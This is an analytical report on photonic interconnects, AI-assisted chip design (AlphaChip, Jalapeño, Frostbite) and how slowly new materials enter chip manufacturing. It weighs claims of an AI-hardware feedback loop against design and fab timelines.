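An ordinary switch is electronic. It converts incoming light to electricity, reads the address on each packet of data, and converts the packet back to light. An optical circuit switch steers the beams with tiny mirrors and skips all three steps.

Google has used such switches in its AI supercomputers since 2020. *TPU v4* (2023), by Norman Jouppi and colleagues at Google, describes a machine with 4,096 of the company's AI chips. Copper links join the chips into blocks of 64, and 48 optical switches join the blocks. Transceivers at the edge of each block still convert the signals, but the optical switches replace a layer of electronic switches and the conversions inside it. Because a mirror reflects fast signals as well as slow ones, Google can upgrade the transceivers and keep the switches.

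The mirrors take milliseconds to move, which is far too slow to direct individual packets. This matters little in training because the same chips exchange data in the same pattern for hours or days. If a block fails, the operator can turn the mirrors to connect a spare. Google, which designed the system, puts the switches and other optical parts at under 5% of its cost and under 3% of its power. These figures exclude the copper links, so they don't directly show how much Google saves compared with Nvidia's networks.

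### Co-packaged optics

Co-packaged optics replaces the pluggable modules at the switch. The parts that convert the signal sit beside the switch chip, so the electrical path shrinks from tens of centimetres to tens of millimetres or less. Nvidia says this cuts the loss from 22 decibels to 4, which means about 40% of the signal's power arrives instead of 0.6%. The link then no longer needs a DSP.

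The switch chip is still electronic, however. In a three-layer network, data can pass through five switches and six links, with a conversion at both ends of each link. Co-packaged optics reduces the energy needed for many of these 12 conversions but doesn't remove any. Nvidia has shown its new switches connected to GPU racks that still use pluggable modules.

Reported energy savings from the optics vary depending on who supplies the figures. The table gives the energy per bit used by the optics at one end of a link, calculated from the stated power and bandwidth.

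| Switch | Pluggable optics | Co-packaged optics | Who supplied the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom Bailly | 19 picojoules per bit | 7 | Meta, from its own tests |
| Nvidia Quantum-X | 20–21 | 5–6 | Patel and colleagues, as an estimate |
| Nvidia Spectrum-X | 16 | 3 | Nvidia |

Nvidia says a pluggable port uses 25 watts and a co-packaged one uses 5 watts, and its technical description specifies ports of 1.6 trillion bits per second. Going from 25 to 5 watts would be a fivefold saving, but Nvidia promised a 3.5-fold saving when it announced the switches in March 2025. Meta found a saving of about 65%. This is the most trustworthy of the three figures because Meta would be a buyer, but it applies only to Broadcom's hardware.

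Products have started to reach data centres:

| System | Bandwidth (trillion bits per second) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom Bailly switch | 51.2 | Limited shipments in July 2026 |
| Nvidia Quantum-X switch | 115.2 | Connects more than 10,000 GPUs at one site |
| Nvidia Spectrum-X switches | Up to 409.6 | In full production |
| Lightmatter switch tray | 204.8 | Built to validate production |
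| Lightmatter accelerator tray | 102.4 | Proof of concept |

The Quantum-X site belongs to Lambda, which announced it on 16 November 2026 as the first large-scale deployment of co-packaged optics. Selected partners were already receiving Spectrum-X in July, according to Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*, and Nvidia now names CoreWeave, Lambda, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as the first adopters. Lightmatter (2026) showed its two trays in October. The accelerator tray puts the optics beside four AI chips instead of beside a switch, so light could replace the copper links between accelerators in a rack.

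Manufacturing now holds co-packaged optics back more than optical performance does. *CPO nears mass production* (Tu, 2026) lists precise alignment, yield, repair, and the supply of lasers, packaging and testing among the obstacles. Some companies are hedging with near-packaged optics, which puts the optical parts close to the chip but keeps them detachable. *Near-packaged optics (NPO) gains ground* (James, 2026) reports that analysts expect it to sell in volume until the end of the decade.

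### What a cluster gains

Large power savings in optics reduce a cluster's total power only slightly. Patel and colleagues estimate that co-packaged optics would cut the power of a three-layer network by 23%, but the network uses only 9% of the cluster's power, so the cluster would save about 2%. Switches with more ports could also make one layer unnecessary, which would raise the cluster's saving to about 4%.

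The cost savings are similar, at 3% to 7% of the cluster's cost, and depend on how much the switch maker charges. The optical parts for one Quantum-X switch cost about $35,000 to $40,000 to supply, compared with $72,000 for a set of pluggable modules. But if Nvidia adds a 60% gross margin, the customer pays $80,000 to $90,000 for those parts.

Lambda makes the power saving look bigger. It lists 3.95 kilowatts for the new switch and 7 for a standard one, but doesn't say whether it measured them. On those figures, the new switches save 658 kilowatts for 10,368 GPUs, which Lambda says could power 470 more GPUs, or 4.5%. That calculation assumes 1.4 kilowatts per GPU and leaves out the equipment around it. Patel and colleagues give 435 megawatts for 200,000 GPUs, or about 2.2 kilowatts each. At that rate, the saving would power about 300 more GPUs, or 3%.

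In Lambda's benchmarks, the new optics carried the same amount of data per second as pluggable optics, but delays were 3.8% shorter within a rack and 10.1% shorter across the largest group tested, so short messages arrive sooner.

Replacing the fast copper links between GPUs with optical ones could make a bigger difference, because many more GPUs could then work as one closely connected group. Drew Alduino, who directs optical infrastructure at Meta, expects groups of more than 256 accelerators to need optical links, according to Converge Digest's *Optica Executive Forum* (2026). Nvidia has so far kept copper for these links because it is cheap and reliable over short distances. Patel and colleagues expect Nvidia to add co-packaged optics in its Feynman generation, after the Rubin Ultra systems planned for 2027.

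Some laboratory claims are far larger. In July 2026, researchers at Peking University reported that optical links had made AI inference more than 100 times faster with one-ninth of the usual computing resources. Zhang (2026) explains in *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough* that the team connected field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits users can reconfigure, and ran algorithms chosen for this system. The speedup is relative to another way of spreading inference over several chips, and the team's version changes both the links and the algorithms.

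The team's optical chip carries 400 gigabits per second, half as much as one port of Nvidia's Quantum-X switch, so the links themselves are not unusually fast. Faster links alone could give a hundredfold gain only if the original system spent at least 99% of its time waiting for data. A training cluster that wasted that much time would be badly designed, so the result is weak evidence of how much optical links could speed up training.

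### Failures and repairs

A training run can stop when a single link fails, so reliability may matter more to customers than a 2% power saving. The best evidence on reliability comes from Meta, which tested 15 of Broadcom's Bailly switches in a hot laboratory. Broadcom (2025) reported that no link dropped out, even briefly, in the first million port-hours (a port-hour is one 400-gigabit port running for an hour). Meta later extended the test to 15 million port-hours, or about 325 days of continuous running.

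The co-packaged ports averaged 2.6 million hours between failures, compared with 0.5 to 1 million for pluggable modules. ServeTheHome's *Broadcom CPO Reliability Testing with TH5-Bailly* reports nearly the same figure, 2.5 million, from Broadcom's slides. A cluster with 100,000 ports would have a failure about once a day at 2.6 million hours, and one every five and a half hours at the 550,000 hours that Meta found for pluggable modules across its data centres.

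But a failed pluggable module usually disables one link, while a failure inside a co-packaged switch could disable up to 64 ports of 800 gigabits and force technicians to remove the whole switch. If every failure disabled all 64 ports, a fivefold drop in failures would still mean about 13 times as many lost ports. The real outcome should be much better because lasers, the parts that fail most often, sit in removable modules. Alduino said in Converge Digest's *PECC Summit* (2025) that Meta had seen no unrepairable failures in the 15 million hours. He also warned that firmware faults and brief link resets can disrupt training even when no part breaks.

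By March 2026, Meta had collected more than 50 million hours of data on a second phase of systems, and the early results still favoured co-packaged optics. Alduino nevertheless said the industry had largely established that it could build such systems but still had to decide whether to do so. Nvidia has named Meta as an early adopter, which suggests that Meta has since decided to use co-packaged optics in at least part of its network.

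Nvidia claims up to 15 times higher reliability for its own switches. Meta tested Broadcom's hardware, so its results don't verify this claim. Lambda found that the optics ran at a median of 36 °C instead of 51 °C, which should help them last. Its published benchmarks don't include failure rates, but its deployment could provide that data after about a year of operation.

### Why links came before optical computing

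In April 2025, Lightmatter said it was putting links first because the problem to solve at the time was "interconnecting millions of chips". The company sells optical links, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise them, but there are also good technical reasons to put them first.

Data travelling more than a few metres already has to be converted to light, so a better optical link makes that conversion more efficient. A photonic processor, by contrast, adds conversions to arithmetic that electronics can do without them. A link only has to distinguish a few signal levels and can correct errors digitally, whereas analog arithmetic needs much higher precision. Customers can also change their links without changing how their models work.

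Photonics will therefore probably spread from links between racks to links between nearby chips, and only later, if at all, to arithmetic. Success with links would help photonic processors by making modulators, lasers and optical packaging cheaper, but it would not solve their problems with memory and precision.

### Conventional engineering or AI discovery?

Published accounts of these products describe conventional engineering. Nvidia credited its switches to joint inventions with TSMC, the laser makers Coherent and Lumentum, the glass company Corning and other suppliers. Its 2025 slides mention hundreds of patents and list the main advances as tiny ring-shaped modulators, optical and electronic chips stacked on top of each other, more efficient lasers and detachable fibre connectors. Neither account credits a material found by AI. Patel and colleagues note that people have described co-packaged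 optics as about to arrive for two decades, so most of the idea's history predates today's AI models.

Engineers may well have used machine learning in the design or testing, and a company would not necessarily mention it in a press release. Still, co-packaged optics is better evidence that AI's demand for computing pays for new hardware than that AI invents it. AI could contribute more to the next versions by helping with alignment, testing and yield, where the products now most need improvement.

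## AI in chip design

AI's role in designing electronic chips is easier to document than its role in optical links, because some companies have said which circuits their models changed and by how much. AI should also be able to speed up its own hardware more easily through chip design than through materials discovery, because existing factories can make the improved circuits and software can check much of the design before manufacturing.

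### From specification to tape-out

Engineers first specify what the chip should do, how fast it should run, and how much power it should use. They then describe the logic in code at the register-transfer level (RTL). Verification engineers test this code for errors. Synthesis software turns it into a network of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits, and layout software places the cells and routes the wires. The company then sends the finished design for manufacture, a step called tape-out.

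| Step | What software can check | Speed of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Estimated performance on today's AI models, but not on those of three years later | Fast for the estimate |
| Logic | Whether a rewritten circuit gives the same outputs as the old one | Fast for small circuits |
| Verification | How much of the code and how many planned situations the tests have covered | Fast for one test, slow for a whole chip |
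| Synthesis | Estimated area, speed and power | Fast for small circuits |
| Layout | Delays, power and manufacturing rules with the real wires in place | Often days |

AI has most to offer in the middle of this process, when engineers write and verify the chip's logic. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese industry analysis, reports that these two tasks can take 12 to 14 months of a two-year project. It also cites ChipAgents, a company that sells AI for this work, which puts them at about 85% of engineering time.

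However, the fast checks can be misleading. According to Huxiu, a circuit that looks better after synthesis is often no better after layout, and finding out can take days. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, has similarly warned that AI agents for hardware cannot simply write, compile and test code as they do with software, according to Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*. Mistakes also cost more, because an error that survives until manufacture can mean months of delay and more than $10 million for a new tape-out.

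### AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve

Google's AlphaChip was the first well-known attempt to use AI in chip design. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues trained a model to place large blocks, such as memories, on a chip one at a time. At the end, the model received a score based on the estimated length of the wires and how crowded they were. The paper reported that the model took under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those of human experts.

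Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) disputed this. They rebuilt the method and found that simulated annealing, a decades-old search technique, usually did better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the test had skipped the model's training on earlier chips, used far less computing power and stopped too soon. Those are serious differences, so the test doesn't show that Google's own version failed. Google has used AlphaChip in several generations of its AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which shows that its engineers find it useful. But a fair comparison with the best alternative would need Google's private designs.

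AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, edits code instead of placing blocks. A language model proposes changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for a coming TPU, and the chip's designers confirmed that the simpler circuit was correct. According to the AlphaEvolve paper, synthesis tools used later in the design process also found the same saving independently, so AlphaEvolve's change may not have improved the finished chip.

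AlphaEvolve's software work had a clearer effect on training. It made one important routine 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. This is a small but complete feedback loop, in which an AI system sped up AI training without a new chip.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño

Jalapeño is the most important example so far, because OpenAI's models changed circuits in a chip that now exists. OpenAI (2026) announced it in June with the chip company Broadcom and said that it had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, a report from SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months from the first hiring. The two figures are compatible because they start at different points:

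| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the team |
| Early 2025 | The nine-month count begins |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| About May 2026 | Engineers begin testing the first chips |
| End of 2026 | Planned start of deployment |
| End of 2027 | Most of the currently scheduled output |

A new chip of this kind typically takes 18 to 24 months to design, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*. Nine months is about half the usual time, and 16 months is only slightly shorter than usual. The fairer count depends on how much of the architecture the team had settled before the "initial design".

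AI is also only one possible reason for the speed. Tom's Hardware notes that Broadcom reuses much of its existing logic across customers' chips, which shortens any project. Shan and colleagues credit AI, but also heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) cites an interview in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the models had worked on components engineers had already optimised, and had saved weeks. The models also helped in other ways, including with verification, but those weeks are a small part of the nine to 15 months by which Jalapeño beat the usual schedule. OpenAI has not published a breakdown of the time saved.

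The circuit work is better documented. OpenAI began using GPT-4o to work on the chip in early 2025, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). The models redesigned adders, multipliers and other arithmetic circuits. One new multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that such changes shrank the standard cells of the vector unit by 13% and those of the matrix unit by 10%. In August it had given Shan and colleagues a lower figure of 8% for the vector circuits.

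These circuits suit AI well because the correct answer to every sum is known and engineers can quickly compare a new version with the old one. Outside OpenAI, the models improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14% on an important block of AMD's flagship GPU. ifeng reports that, by OpenAI's estimate, this took less than five months and would normally have taken about a year. AMD has already included some of the changes in a chip it sent for manufacture. The gains for its next flagship CPU, a general-purpose processor, were below 10%.

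A 14% gain in one block does not make the whole chip 14% better. Even a 14% gain in the whole chip's energy efficiency would equal only about five months of progress at the recent rate of 40% a year.

### Where Jalapeño's efficiency comes from

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the Jalapeño chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200 and GB300. OpenAI tested the chips on three openly available language models and divided each chip's output by its rated power. SemiAnalysis staff watched the runs in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers. The tests also used single requests of a fixed length, which are easier to tune for than the long sessions of an AI agent.

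Shan and colleagues consider Blackwell an unfair comparison, because Jalapeño uses a newer type of memory and will compete with Rubin. They still put Jalapeño ahead of Rubin's published July results in output per megawatt and about level with them in output per dollar. Both systems were immature at the time. A revised Jalapeño, already in the factory in August, should do about 25% more work per watt than the version OpenAI tested.

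AI's circuit changes can explain only a small part of Jalapeño's advantage over Blackwell. A 10% smaller matrix unit would leave room for about 11% more of the same circuits, but the measured gain was 50% to 90%. Memory probably matters more. How quickly a language model writes its answer depends mainly on how fast the chip can read memory, and Jalapeño reads 15.4 trillion bytes per second, compared with 8 trillion for a GB300. Memory manufacturers supplied much of that improvement, and OpenAI's engineers contributed an architecture that keeps data close to the circuits that use it.

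AI also helped with the software that runs on the chip. OpenAI says that for selected parts of one model, AI-written routines ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those by human experts. Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double at some settings in under two weeks. Software can be improved long after a chip's design goes to the factory, without waiting for new chips to be made, so AI may speed up hardware more by writing better software for it than by shrinking its circuits.

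Little of this affects training directly. Jalapeño is an inference chip, and Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia and others. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* adds that the four-bit format in which Jalapeño is fastest may not be precise enough for training. The chip's speed falls from 13.4 quadrillion operations per second in four-bit arithmetic to 3.4 quadrillion in eight-bit.

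OpenAI describes a "flywheel" in which better infrastructure leads to better models, more revenue and then more infrastructure. Much of this flywheel is the financial loop that 80,000 Hours describes.

### Redwood and Frostbite

The startup Architect Labs gives AI a much larger share of the work. In August 2026, it announced Redwood, an accelerator for running AI models in robots, drones and other small devices. Two people wrote the specification, and the company's AI system then wrote all the logic, tests, drivers and other low-level software in under two weeks. After a change to the specification, the system can usually produce and check a new version within 48 hours.

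Peddie (2026), in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls the Redwood project "a prototype and a projection". For now, Redwood runs language models on a reconfigurable chip, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). This is good evidence that the logic works, but weaker evidence of its speed and power use, because an FPGA needs far more area and energy than a chip made for the purpose. Architect Labs used measurements from the FPGA to project that a Redwood chip made by Samsung with an 8-nanometre process would have 3.4 times the performance per watt of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots.

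To become a product, Redwood would need a finished layout that meets its speed and power targets on a particular factory's process, followed by tape-out, manufacture, testing and packaging. The company reports that its tests covered over 95% of the code and of the planned situations, and that the first version on the FPGA had no bugs. This is a strong result for two weeks' work, but a manufacturer would still worry about situations missing from the test plan.

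Frostbite, a bolder design, followed in November. Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) describes a CPU built around interaction nets, which represent a program as a graph of connected nodes. The processor runs the program by replacing connected pairs of nodes. No two of these pairs overlap, so it can replace many at once without changing the result. A program that solves a small chess puzzle, placing five queens so that none attacks another, needs 3,183 replacements, but the longest chain that has to happen in order is only 262, so on average about 12 can happen at once.

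People chose 25 test programs, and the AI agents could tune the design on ten of them. Frostbite achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional processor core across all 25 programs, and 3.83 times on the 15 that the agents had not tuned for, according to Downing (2026) in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*. These figures imply about six times the performance per watt on the other ten, so tuning helped a lot, but most of the gain carried over to new programs.

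The comparison has other limits. The conventional core was an in-order design, which runs instructions in their original sequence, whereas the fastest CPUs rearrange them to avoid waiting. Three of the tests came from a standard benchmark but were 64 times smaller than usual, and small problems fit more easily into the local memories that Frostbite relies on.

Frostbite is closer to manufacture than Redwood in one respect, because the agents produced a complete layout. But nobody has made the chip, so none of its figures were measured on a finished chip. Software makers would also have to support a new instruction set, the basic commands that a processor can carry out. And since accelerators do most of the arithmetic in AI training, even a successful Frostbite would add little to training compute. It matters for a hardware loop because it is evidence that AI can explore unfamiliar architectures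 as well as trim existing circuits.

### Inverse design of optical components

Optical components also suit automated design, because software can accurately simulate how light passes through a small structure. An engineer usually starts with a familiar shape, such as a ring or a splitter, and adjusts its dimensions. In inverse design, the engineer instead specifies where the light should go, and a program works out the shape.

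The program divides a small area into thousands of pixels, each either silicon or glass. It then uses the adjoint method to calculate how a small change to any pixel would affect the result. Instead of the thousands of simulations needed to test each pixel separately, this method takes two. In one, light travels forwards through the device, and in the other, it travels backwards from the desired output. The program adjusts all the pixels, repeats the process, and ends up with an irregular pattern that few engineers would have drawn.

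Piggott and colleagues at Stanford made such a device in 2015. It separates two infrared colours used in fibre optics and fits in a square 2.8 micrometres across. It loses about 2 decibels, or 37% of the light. That may be acceptable for one component in a link, but ten in a row would let through only 1% of the light, which is too little for a large photonic processor.

This method uses physics and calculus, not machine learning. AI can help where manufactured components differ from the simulation. Gostimirovic and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on electron-microscope images of manufactured shapes to predict how the process rounds corners and fills small gaps. The networks then adjust a design before manufacture to bring the finished component closer to the intended shape.

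Inverse design can produce a component that multiplies by a matrix. Nikkhah and colleagues (2024) made such devices for 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 matrices, each using a single patterned region instead of a mesh of interferometers. The devices save space, but their weights are fixed in the pattern, and a photonic processor would still need the converters and memory that use most of its energy.

### Ricursive's case for a loop

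AlphaChip's creators, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, left Google and founded Ricursive Intelligence to build a loop between AI and hardware. They argue that AI will design better chips, which will produce better AI, according to The Star's *Silicon Valley wants to build AI that can improve AI on its own* (2026). The company has raised $335 million. Goldie told VKTR that "the multi-year chip design process is holding back the field".

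The argument depends first on how long design takes. *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*, by Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors, gives 18 to 36 months for the most advanced chips. Manufacturing then adds more time. Jalapeño will need about 25 months to get from tape-out to the bulk of its output. Nvidia reaches its first customers sooner. Rubin taped out in October 2025, and systems had begun to ship by August 2026, ten months later.

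Suppose each generation of chips doubles performance per dollar, and a new generation starts only when the last one has arrived:

| Design time | Annual growth, waiting 25 months for most of the output | Annual growth, waiting 10 months for first shipments |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 18% | 28% |
| 9 months | 28% | 55% |
| None | 39% | 130% |

A large training run needs tens of thousands of chips, so the relevant delay is usually longer than ten months. With the 25-month wait, even instant design would only about double the growth rate. The table also overstates the benefit of Ricursive's approach, because it assumes that shorter cycles still bring a full doubling. Faster chip design doesn't speed up new manufacturing processes or memory, so a chip designed six months after the last one would often have to use the same ones. OpenAI is also developing its second and third chips in parallel,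 so some of the design time already doesn't add to the gap between chips.

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said in 2023 that the inference performance of a single Nvidia GPU had risen about 1,000-fold in ten years. He attributed only a factor of 2.5 to better manufacturing processes. Simpler number formats contributed a factor of 16, more complex instructions a factor of 12.5, and skipping zeros a factor of 2. By his account, design decisions produced most of the improvement, which supports Ricursive's focus. But some of those gains are hard to repeat, because chips that already calculate with four-bit numbers leave little room to reduce precision further.

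Cheaper design could also help by making more specialised chips practical, even if no single chip improved faster. Sequoia Capital estimates that designing a three-nanometre chip costs $600 million to $650 million, of which labour makes up 50% to 70%. A company that makes a million accelerators spends about $600 per chip on design, so cutting that cost would barely change the price. The saving would matter much more to a company that wants only 20,000 chips for one kind of model. Ricursive hopes to serve such customers by making them "designless", in the words of Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*.

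The claim that better chips lead to better AI chip designers has the least evidence of any part of the argument. OpenAI's models helped design Jalapeño, but no published result shows that Jalapeño has helped produce a model that designs chips better. Even if better chips did have this effect, the loop would accelerate only if *r* were above one.

Limited access to data could slow that return. Most real designs, and the records of what went wrong with them, belong to chip companies. In September 2026, OpenAI and the design-software company Synopsys agreed to develop a model that operates Synopsys's tools directly and learns from their results. Huxiu expects that such a model may still need the chip companies' own data. Those companies are also cautious about adopting AI design tools. In a typical trial, a team of fewer than ten people uses a tool for 12 to 18 months before the company decides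 whether to expand its use.

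## From a laboratory material to a production chip

A new material, unlike a new circuit design, changes the manufacturing process. A leading-edge chip takes hundreds of steps, and each one can damage what earlier steps left on the wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips at once. After researchers find a material, fitting it into this sequence can take years. Hafnium-based insulators, which Intel introduced in its processors in 2007, are a good example because Intel's engineers published an account of the work with dates.

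### How hafnium got into transistors

Inside a transistor, a thin insulator separates the channel from the gate, the electrode that switches the current on and off. For almost 40 years, that insulator was silicon dioxide (silica). The gate controls the channel well only if the insulator has a high capacitance, which per unit of area is:

C = ε₀k/t

Here *k* is the dielectric constant, *t* is the thickness and ε₀ is a constant of nature. Engineers raised the capacitance by making the silica thinner. *The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007) reports that by 2003 the layer was 1.2 nanometres thick, or about five atoms. Electrons can tunnel through a layer this thin, and the leakage had risen about a hundredfold in two years. An insulator with six times silica's dielectric constant could be 7.2 nanometres thick and have the same capacitance, and far fewer electrons would get through.

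Intel's candidates included hafnium dioxide and oxides of aluminium, titanium, zirconium and other metals. For the first two years, they all worked poorly. Electric charge got stuck where the insulator met the electrode, so a test device behaved differently each time it switched. Intel had deposited the films in two ways, by knocking atoms off a solid target onto the wafer and by letting gases react on the wafer's surface. Both methods left tiny gaps and pockets that trapped the charge.

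The engineers then tried atomic layer deposition, in which a gas reacts with the wafer and the reaction stops once a single layer of atoms covers it. The machine pumps out the gas and lets in a second one, which adds the next layer in the same way. Hafnium and zirconium films grown like this were much more stable. A better list of candidates would not have saved those two years, because hafnium was already on the list, and an AI that ranked materials by the early measurements would have rejected it.

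The silicon gate caused the next failure. Transistors with the new insulator needed too much voltage to turn on, and vibrations in the insulator slowed the electrons in the channel. Simulations by Intel and others suggested that a metal gate, with hundreds of times as many electrons as a silicon one, would screen out the vibrations, and experiments confirmed this. But processors contain two types of transistor, so Intel had to find a suitable metal for each.

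Chipmakers normally built the gate first and later heated the wafer to repair damage from other steps, but many metals could not withstand that heat. IBM kept this order, while Intel chose to add the metal after the heating. Intel's method meant putting down a temporary layer and later removing it, which competitors thought might cost too much. Intel put the extra cost at about 3% per wafer, according to Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium-based transistors* (2008).

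| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| About 1996 | Intel begins its research |
| 1997 | Two industry groups fund a centre where researchers from 14 universities test hundreds of material combinations |
| Mid-2003 | Intel builds good transistors with a hafnium-based insulator and metal gates |
| Late 2004 | Intel commits its next generation of processors to them |
| January 2006 | A memory test chip with over a billion transistors works |
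| January 2007 | The first processors work |
| November 2007 | Intel launches the product |

It took about seven years to get a good transistor and more than four to turn it into a product. The total of about 11 years is near the low end of the 10 to 20 years that an expert in Zhan's report gave for new materials in general.

The new transistors carried 25% more current than the previous generation at the same leakage, or leaked less than a fifth as much at the same current. Bohr and colleagues say that Intel could have kept shrinking transistors without the new materials, but that the smaller ones would hardly have worked better. Hafnium therefore mostly kept an existing trend going.

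The earlier switch from aluminium to copper wires did not change the transistor, but Bohr and colleagues call it a major upheaval. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography took much longer than hafnium to reach production, because it needed a new light source, new mirrors and new light-sensitive chemicals. Researchers first printed patterns with it in the mid-1980s, and chipmakers began using it in volume production only around 2019.

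### Contamination, yield and ageing

Chip factories restrict which elements may enter their machines. Small amounts of some metals can spread through silicon and create defects that trap or leak charge, so a new metal may need separate machines. This also affects photonics, because many optical modulators use lithium niobate. Lithium moves easily through silica, so chipmakers are wary of allowing the crystal into transistor factories.

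Temperature can rule out a material that works in a laboratory. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026), in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, report that growing high-quality two-dimensional semiconductors can require temperatures above 800 °C, hot enough to damage structures already on the wafer. Imec is working on a way to grow the films elsewhere and transfer them at a lower temperature. But the transfer often damages the films and is hard to do at factory scale.

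Etching has to remove a material in some places without eating into the layers beneath. After that, enough chips have to work. A simple model gives the yield as:

Y = e^(−DA)

*D* is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre, and *A* is the chip's area in square centimetres. If a process has 0.1 defects per square centimetre and a new material adds another 0.1, the yield of a one-square-centimetre chip falls from 90% to 82%. The yield of an eight-square-centimetre chip, close to the largest that today's machines can print in one piece, falls from 45% to 20%. New materials are therefore harder to introduce in large AI processors, though designers can improve the yield by including spare circuits.

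Chipmakers usually test a new process on memory first, because memory's regular pattern makes defects easy to find. TSMC is doing this with A14, a process it plans to put into volume production in 2028. A14's yield on a 256-megabit test memory was already close to 90% in July 2026, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Much of the remaining work is on reliability, more complex chips and production capacity.

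A chip that works today may also fail in three years. Engineers test for this by ageing chips faster with heat and high voltage. For many kinds of wear, heat speeds up ageing by a factor of:

exp[(E/k_B)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

The temperatures are in kelvin, k_B is Boltzmann's constant, and *E* is the energy barrier that atoms or charges must cross to cause the damage. If *E* is 0.7 eV, a chip at 125 °C ages 78 times as fast as one at 55 °C, so a test of 1,000 hours, or six weeks, represents about nine years of use. If *E* is 0.5 eV, the same test represents about two and a half years. Engineers have to test a new material at several temperatures to find its *E*. Raising the temperature further would save time, but it could cause failures that never happen in normal use.

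Ageing was a central worry with hafnium insulators. John Suehle of the US standards institute NIST told Physics Today that people had never expected such insulators to be commercially viable, because trapped charge made the transistors' behaviour drift over time.

### New machines and chemical supplies

Molybdenum, which is replacing tungsten in some chips, is a more recent example. Its main use in chips so far is in flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. Chemists have known the metal since the eighteenth century, so none of the delay came from discovering it. Wong and colleagues write that molybdenum is harder to work with than tungsten in almost every way. It oxidises easily, and stress in the deposited metal can warp or crack the wafer.

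Samsung solved part of the problem by growing a thin layer of molybdenum nitride, converting it to pure molybdenum and then depositing the rest of the metal on top. It needed large benefits to justify the trouble, and it reports 40% lower contact resistance and 94% fewer failures in lifetime tests.

The precursor, the chemical that carries the metal into the machine, was another obstacle. Tungsten's precursor can be a liquid that evaporates easily, but molybdenum's is a solid. The machine has to turn that solid directly into gas and deliver the gas evenly, Ashtiani (2026) explains in *Scaling 3D chips with molybdenum-based metallisation*. Lam Research, the toolmaker where Ashtiani runs the metal deposition business, had to develop both the precursor and its delivery system with chemical suppliers.

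Those suppliers then had to build plants. Air Liquide (2025) has made molybdenum precursors in Japan since 2023 and opened a much larger plant in South Korea in 2025, which was supplying two early adopters when it opened. Lam unveiled its production machine in February 2025, when Micron was already using it to make flash memory. Silicon Semiconductor's *Lam Research ushers in new era of semiconductor metallisation* reports that some factories for advanced processors had also begun to adopt it, but that work with DRAM makers was still in development. DRAM is the part of the market that matters most for training, because AI accelerators use it as their memory.

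Ruthenium is entering chips gradually. Chen and Hsiao report in *Applied Materials unveils material breakthroughs for chip miniaturization and energy-efficient computing* that in 2024 Applied Materials introduced what it called the first use of ruthenium in high-volume production. The ruthenium helps line copper wires and does not replace them. The company says the new wiring has up to 25% less resistance.

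Wires made entirely of ruthenium are still in the laboratory. Imec has made two layers of them, with lines repeating every 16 nanometres, and more than 80% of its test structures worked. Its roadmap has ruthenium replacing copper in the lowest wiring layer between the A14 and A10 generations, so the change may not come until around 2030. Ruthenium does well in materials searches partly because it might not need the layers that surround copper. But Semiconductor Engineering's *The End Of Copper Interconnects?* describes an experiment in which imec still used a 1.5-nanometre liner to make the metal stick and protect the insulator, and such a liner takes up some of the space that ruthenium was supposed to free.

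### How long each step takes now

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July 2026 that developing a process such as A14, building the capacity and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years. "There are no shortcuts," he added. Some of that time goes into choosing what to try, and some into waiting for machines and buildings:

| Step | Current duration | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| One wafer's trip through a two-nanometre factory | Typically 120 days | Processing and queues |
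| Making and packaging an order of chips | Four to six months | Processing |
| Reaching a commercial yield after tape-out | About a year | Diagnosing faults, then testing the fixes |
| Converting part of an existing factory | About a year | Installing machines |
| Building a new factory | Two to three years | Construction |
| Bringing a new factory to full output | One to two years | Installing machines and improving yield |

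The wafer time comes from *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025). Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years* gives the time for an order and adds that customers have to reserve capacity about six months before production starts. The yield figure is from Futurum Group's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*, which says older processes needed only three to six months. SemiWiki quotes Wei on the times for new factories. Global Semi Research describes the conversion, a TSMC project that should add 25,000 wafers a month without a new building.

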